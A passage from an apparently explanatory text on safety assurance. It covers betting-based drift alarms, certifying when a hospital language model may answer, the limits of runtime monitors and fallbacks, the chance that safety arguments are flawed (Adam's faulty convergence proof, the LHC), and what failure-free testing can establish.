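| Share of new errors in the old largest tenth | Journeys to alarm with the bet above | Journeys to alarm with the best bet |
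|---|---|---|
| 41% (roadworks double every error) | 21 | 14 |
| 30% (half of journeys are in rain) | 37 | 30 |
| 20% | 104 | 104 |
| 14.5% (a closed road disrupts 5% of journeys) | No dependable alarm | 460 |
| 11% | No dependable alarm | 8,500 |

A small rise in the share of journeys missed causes fewer extra misses per journey, but it can cause more in total because the alarm takes longer to sound. Even with the best bet, the company's 90% intervals miss about 6 journeys beyond the expected 10% before the alarm when the share is 30%, 21 when it is 14.5% and 85 when it is 11%.

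The gambler also loses money while nothing is wrong, and after 1,000 ordinary journeys the capital has typically fallen to about 10⁻¹⁶. If the share then rises to 20%, the alarm takes about 930 journeys to sound instead of 104. The company can shorten this delay by keeping most of the starting capital in reserve and beginning a new bet at each journey. If it stakes 1/(*k*(*k* + 1)) of the starting capital at journey *k*, the stakes add up to 1, the limit on false alarms still holds, and the alarm takes about 415 journeys.

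The company also adds the new errors to the record it uses to rank later ones, so the changed conditions gradually start to look normal. A small change may never trigger the alarm. This bet also misses changes that make errors smaller, such as a new bus lane.

### When a language model may answer

Khosravi and Huo reverse the bet, so that growing capital is evidence that acting is safe. In their main example, a hospital runs its own language model to answer clinical questions and updates the model every week. A rule-based program, the verifier, checks each answer's dosages, contraindications and guideline citations. The hospital's contract allows at most 5% of released answers to be flagged by the verifier.

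The model answers each question five times, and its confidence is the share of answers that agree with the majority. For each of 15 confidence thresholds, the method keeps a separate capital and bets that fewer than 5% of the answers that pass the threshold are bad. With one possible stake, each good answer multiplies the capital by 1.025 and each bad one by 0.525. If exactly 5% are bad, the average multiplier is 1.

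The method certifies a threshold once that threshold's capital is large enough. The model then answers whenever its confidence passes the most permissive certified threshold. If no threshold is certified, the model doesn't answer.

Certification can take thousands of answers. If the hospital accepts a 5% chance of a false certificate across all 15 thresholds, the capital must reach about 490. With the stake above, a threshold that lets through 1% bad answers needs about 340 answers. A threshold that lets through 4% needs about 5,500, even with the best stake.

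Khosravi and Huo tested the method on 480 streams of questions from eight specialist benchmarks, on 160 streams designed to shift adversarially, and in live trials with 10,300 rounds in which the model kept learning. They report that only their method, of the ten they compared directly, both maintained its guarantee and kept answering in every setting.

The guarantee allows more than 5% bad answers at first. Its limit is 5% plus an allowance that shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of released answers. If the unspecified constant in the main term is 1, the allowance is about 7 percentage points after 1,000 answers and 0.7 points after 100,000. A hospital that must never exceed 5% would need to set a lower target.

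The proof also assumes that less confident answers are at least as likely to be bad as more confident ones, and that the model's behaviour drifts by no more than a stated amount between restarts of the bet. The method counts a harmful answer as good if the verifier doesn't flag it. It is most useful when the hospital has to release answers before the checks finish, because otherwise the hospital can withhold every flagged answer.

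### What a monitor can't fix

Some assumptions concern things that no sensor measures. Crenshaw notes that a car's sensors can detect wheel slip but not ice itself. But by the time the wheels slip, the car may already be too close to stop. A monitor can also miss a false assumption because its sensor has failed. If a distance sensor is stuck at 60 metres, the braking vehicle's monitor will never switch.

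Crenshaw addressed part of this problem on a test track where cameras located model cars, which sometimes collided. She improved the vision software so that it identified and located the cars correctly at least 99% of the time, and made it report its confidence. Cars stopped when their position was too uncertain. This does not help when the software reports high confidence in a wrong result.

A monitor adds less protection when it fails under the same conditions as the controller. Suppose an advanced controller enters a dangerous state once every 1,000 hours and the monitor misses one such state in 100. If the failures are independent, an accident happens about once every 100,000 hours. If heavy rain causes every dangerous state and also prevents the monitor from detecting it, an accident can happen once every 1,000 hours.

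The fallback can fail too. In Daneshmand and colleagues' experiments on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, 8.7% of the recovery policy's interventions ended in a fall. A physical fault can also change the plant so that the proof for the baseline controller no longer applies. For example, a damaged wing changes how an aircraft responds to both the advanced and baseline controllers.

The Simplex architecture requires that a system's functions can be split into a minimum that keeps it safe and extra features that it can give up. Crenshaw calls the architecture useless without that split. An infusion pump that lets patients give themselves painkillers can safely withhold another dose, but a ventilator can't safely stop when its software detects an error. Ariane 5's inertial system had the fallback of shutting down its processor, but a launcher can't steer without orientation data.

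## The probability that the argument itself is flawed

Robust designs and runtime monitors protect against errors that someone anticipated, but not against a mistake in the proof behind them or something the designers left out because they didn't know about it. An analyst can account for these by estimating how likely the argument is to be wrong and including that probability in the risk estimate.

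Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, set out how to do this for catastrophes that experts consider very unlikely. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the event that the argument about it is sound. Then

P(*X*) = P(*X*|*A*) · P(*A*) + P(*X*|not *A*) · P(not *A*)

A safety report gives only P(*X*|*A*), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose that figure is one in a billion, and a reader thinks the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed and that catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening if it is. The case where the argument is sound contributes just under one in a billion to the total probability, and the case where it is flawed contributes one in a million, so the total is about 1,000 times the reported risk. If the catastrophe did happen, the odds would be about 1,000 to 1 that the argument had been flawed.

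The correction matters only when the reported risk is very small and the stakes are very high. Adding one in a million to a reported risk of 10% makes no practical difference. An extra one in a million chance of disaster is worth a second study if the disaster would kill a billion people, but not if it would be a house fire.

### Theory, model and calculation

Ord and colleagues divide soundness into an adequate theory, an adequate model derived from it, and correct calculations. "Adequate" means accurate enough for the purpose, as Newton's mechanics is for many problems but not for the orbits of electrons. If the calculations are correct or incorrect independently of the rest,

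P(*A*) = P(theory) · P(model|theory) · P(calculations)

With 99.9% confidence in the theory and 99% in each of the others, the chance of a flaw is about 2.1%.

Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was a failure of theory. He based it on the planet's heat, before anyone knew that radioactive decay adds to that heat. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 through a failure of calculation, because one piece of software used imperial units where another required metric ones.

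Errors of theory, model and calculation can overlap. Ord and colleagues list the Ariane 5 explosion as a calculation error, although the number conversion that failed had been safe on Ariane 4's trajectory. For a controller, a mistake in the proof means the guarantee may not hold even for the modelled system, while an inadequate theory or model means a correctly proven guarantee may not apply to the real machine.

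### How often arguments are wrong

Ord and colleagues looked for error rates in other fields. In a database of biomedical papers, journals had retracted about 6 per 100,000. According to a statistical model, the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many serious flaws never lead to a retraction, so their true rate is probably higher. On the other hand, only 62% of the retractions between 1982 and 2002 were for honest errors.

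To estimate how often people make arithmetic slips, they used studies of hospital drug charts, which suggest that staff get the dose wrong 1% to 2% of the time. They assumed that risk analysts are more careful and suggested an error rate of about 1 in 1,000 per simple calculation. At that rate, an argument with 30 calculations has about a 3% chance of containing a slip. The error rate was higher in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, where about 11% of the statistical results had errors, mostly from rounding and transcription.

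These rates are a poor guide to how often theorems are wrong. The studies date from 2008 or earlier and cover work unlike a mathematical proof. Mathematicians can often repair a faulty step without changing the theorem, and a computer can check every step of a formal proof. But a long proof in the appendix of a machine learning paper may get little checking. The rates also leave out correct proofs about the wrong model, which are probably the greater danger for controllers.

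### The convergence proof for Adam

Adam is an algorithm that adjusts a neural network's weights to reduce its loss. In the paper that introduced it, Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba claimed to prove that its average regret goes to zero under certain conditions. Regret is the total loss minus the loss of the best fixed choice in hindsight. *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (Reddi, Kale and Kumar, 2018, revised 2019) showed that both the proof and the claim were false.

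Adam divides each step by the square root of a running average of recent squared gradients, where a gradient is the slope of the loss with respect to a weight. The proof assumed that this division never makes the effective step size grow. But a large gradient raises the average and shrinks the steps, and as the average falls, the steps grow again.

The counterexample has one adjustable number *x* between −1 and 1. The loss is 3*x* on every third step and −*x* on the other two. Any slope above 2 can replace the 3 with suitable settings. The three losses add up to *x*, so the best choice is −1. Plain gradient descent gets there because it moves *x* 3 units left and 2 units right in each cycle.

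Suppose Adam has no momentum and its average keeps 10% of its old value at each step. The large gradient enters the average before Adam divides by it, so *x* moves left by only 1.05 units. The average then shrinks, and the two small gradients move *x* right by 0.76 and 0.97 units. Each cycle moves *x* right by about 0.68 units overall, until it settles at +1, the worst point in the range.

Most users keep far more of the old average, often 99.9%. At that setting, the general counterexample of Reddi and colleagues needs an occasional slope on the order of 1,000. Heilman and Mohanty (2026) proved in *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* that a three-step counterexample with slopes no larger than 3 exists for any fixed settings. The large slope in their example must be close to 2. With the common settings of 0.9 for momentum and 0.999 for the average, their formulas allow it to exceed 2 by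 only about 0.00005. Adam still goes to the wrong end, but its average loss is within 0.00004 of the best possible, a difference no user would notice.

Reddi and colleagues proposed a repair called AMSGrad, which divides by the largest average so far, so the steps can't grow again. In *On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version*, Tran and Le (2019) found a mistake in AMSGrad's proof. To get an upper bound on a sum, the proof replaced a varying coefficient with its largest value, which works only if no term is negative. In Tran and Le's example, the second term is negative. They found the same mistake in Kingma and Ba's proof and in three other papers. Reddi and colleagues published a corrected proof 12 days later, which added a constant factor missing from the original result but preserved AMSGrad's guarantee, unlike Adam's, which did not hold.

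People kept using Adam after the discovery. Heilman and Mohanty note that it still appears to be more widely used than AMSGrad, and they list BERT, GPT-3, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3 as language models trained with Adam or its variant AdamW. As with the Atari-playing networks, training can go well without a convergence theorem. A false theorem is also much less dangerous here than in a system where the first sign of failure is an accident, because developers can watch the loss during training and change the settings if it stops falling.

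### Confidence inside and outside an argument

A mistake in a safety report could have made the risk look too high instead of too low. In the one-in-a-billion example, the total probability falls by only 0.1% if catastrophe is impossible when the argument is flawed, but rises about a millionfold if catastrophe is certain in that case. Ord and colleagues add that for an event reported as almost certain, doubt about the argument lowers the probability instead.

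The blogger Scott Alexander makes the same point in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* with an election forecast. In his example, a model gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning, and we have no other information. That figure is the confidence inside the argument, which assumes the model is sound, while the confidence outside it must allow for bugs, bad data and muddled reasoning. If the incumbent's chance would be 50% without the model, and the model has a 1% chance of being worthless, we should be at most 99.5% confident that the incumbent will win.

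Alexander makes an exception for lotteries. If Bob is one of a billion players, his chance of winning is one in a billion, and we needn't raise that estimate to allow for the possibility that we might have misunderstood the lottery. Someone may have rigged it, but we have no more reason to think they rigged it for Bob than for anyone else. The exception fails if the mistake would favour everyone, as when the organisers split the jackpot a billion ways. So a low probability needs correcting when it is low because of a strong argument, but not when it is low only because there are many equally likely outcomes.

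The hardest number to find is P(*X*|not *A*). With a reported risk of one in a billion and a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, it determines nearly the whole result:

| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| Certain | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 500 million |

Alexander's election example suggests using the probability we would have given without the argument. This works for elections because they happen often, but we have no similar record for estimating the chance that a new physics experiment will destroy the planet. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, expect expert judgement to remain part of safety cases because claims about safety are rarely certain. Even without an estimate, the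 first row of the table gives an upper limit. A limit of 1 in 1,000 may be acceptable for a robot that sorts parcels, but not for an experiment that could kill everyone.

Another objection is that the doubt never ends, since any argument that the first argument is sound could also be flawed. Ord and colleagues reply that the doubt only has to become small compared with the stakes, and that independent arguments can reduce it. They also apply the objection to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and the reported risk of one in a billion should stand, the combined estimate is still about one in 10 million. Their method also doesn't forbid harmless acts such as dropping a pencil. Nobody knows of a way for a dropped pencil to destroy the world, so dropping it seems no more likely to do so than not dropping it, and the two risks cancel.

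### Black holes and the Large Hadron Collider

Some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole that swallows the Earth. A common reply was that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions for billions of years without harm. Alexander cites online commenters who used this argument to put the risk as low as 1 in 10²⁵. But a black hole made by a cosmic ray might move fast enough to fly straight through the Earth, while one made in the LHC might not. If we are only 99% confident in the argument, it can lower our estimate of the risk by at most a factor of 100.

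In 2008 the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano published a safety analysis that didn't rely on this argument alone. As Ord and colleagues describe it, the analysis has three layers:

1. Several physical theories predict that such black holes would evaporate almost at once.
2. If they didn't evaporate, they would probably keep their electric charge. Matter would then slow down the ones made by cosmic rays too, so the Earth's survival would again be evidence of safety.
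3. If they were both stable and neutral, they would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it or quickly destroy white dwarfs and neutron stars. These stars are dense enough to capture black holes made by cosmic rays, yet astronomers observe that they survive far longer than this would allow.

The last layer holds even if the theory of evaporation is wrong, so the whole argument is much stronger than any single layer. Ord and colleagues still didn't consider it conclusive. If society tolerates at most 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, and a catastrophe would kill 6.5 billion people, the risk must be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the chance that the analysis is flawed is 1 in 10,000, the chance of catastrophe given a flaw must be below about 0.15%, and they saw no good reason to assume it was that low. They stress that these numbers are only illustrative.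 The LHC has not destroyed the Earth, but this is limited evidence that it was safe, because nobody would have survived to observe a catastrophe.

An earlier accelerator in the US had operated for five years on a flawed safety argument. Its safety report relied on the survival of planets and stars to limit the risk of creating a destructive form of matter. In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems. Their corrected estimate of the risk from accelerators was below one in a trillion per year. The earlier bound for that form of matter had been two in a billion, so correcting the flaw didn't make the accelerator look more dangerous.

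### When a second argument helps

Suppose two arguments support the same claim and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. The chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million if the flaws are independent, but 1 in 10,000 if a flaw in one makes a flaw in the other 10% likely. Arguments can share flaws when one builds on another. For example, Reddi and colleagues based AMSGrad's proof on Kingma and Ba's analysis and repeated one of its mistakes.

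In *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, Littlewood and Wright (2007) calculated how much a second argument adds to confidence in a claim. In their model, the claim is that a safety system fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands. One argument relies on failure-free tests, judged by an oracle, which is whatever decides if an output is correct. The other relies on verification against a specification. An error in the specification makes an error in the oracle more likely, because the same misunderstanding can cause both.

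In one example, an expert thinks the specification and the oracle are each 80% likely to be correct and gives a 10% chance that both are wrong. Verification alone leaves a 12% doubt about the claim, testing alone leaves 7.4%, and the two together leave 6.2%, so verification adds little to the tests. If errors in the specification and the oracle were independent, the chance that both are wrong would be only 4%, and the combined doubt would fall to about 3.2%.

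In the most favourable example, each argument alone leaves a doubt of 12%, and the two together leave 4.5%. But in this example the oracle is correct 71% of the time when the specification is wrong and only 38% of the time when the specification is right, the opposite of what one would expect. Reversing this association, while keeping the overall probabilities that the oracle and the specification are correct the same, raises the combined doubt to about 9%.

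Good test results can lower confidence in a claim. In another example, 17,921 tests without a failure cut an expert's confidence from 99.6% to 67%. The expert had expected about seven failures, so seeing none suggested that the oracle was missing them. Littlewood and Wright found this case by numerical search and take no position on whether real experts hold such beliefs.

### What failure-free trials establish

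Trials test the actual system, so they can reveal failures from causes that nobody modelled. Suppose each trial fails independently with probability *p*. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence, we set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = −3.00. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

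*p* ≈ 3/*n*

By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after 3,000 trials without a failure is about 1 in 1,000. If the true rate were higher, a run that long without a failure would happen less than 5% of the time. If one trial fails, the same limit requires about 4,700 trials.

A test record can also help estimate P(*X*|not *A*). If a braking controller passes 3,000 representative trials, its failure rate is probably below 1 in 1,000 per stop even if its safety proof is wrong. If the proof has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the possibility of a flaw adds a risk of around one in a million per stop.

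The rule also shows that testing is impractical for very low failure rates. Bounding the failure rate at one in a billion hours takes 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, which is about 340,000 years for one machine or 34 years for 10,000 machines. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a requirement of one failure in a billion missions of ten hours each. It calculates that the expected time to observe one failure would be over a million years with one copy and 114 years with 10,000.

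They make an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and that engineers can test quickly. If such a system acts once a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing takes 1.3 years instead of a million. This doesn't shorten testing for a flight controller, which needs ten or more inputs per second. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the international safety standard IEC 61508 also recognises how hard it is to demonstrate extremely high reliability by probabilistic testing.

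Fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement doesn't solve the problem. For one program Butler and Finelli examined, the extrapolation reached the target only after 23 bugs were fixed, and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years.

Another approach is to run three separately written programs and use the majority output. If each fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two or more fail together about three times in a trillion runs. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

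More reliable programs might fail independently, but testing can't establish that either. Suppose each program fails once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in 10 million hours, about 300 times as often as independence would imply. A test lasting 100 years would still have a 92% chance of showing no joint failure.

These limits apply only to the conditions that the trials sampled. Littlewood and Wright assume that the tests perfectly represent real use, which they call unrealistic. Suppose 1% of a car's emergency stops happen on ice. If 3,000 trials without a failure include ice in that proportion, only 30 are on ice, so the upper limit on the failure rate on ice is about 10%. If all 3,000 are on dry roads, they set no limit on the failure rate on ice.
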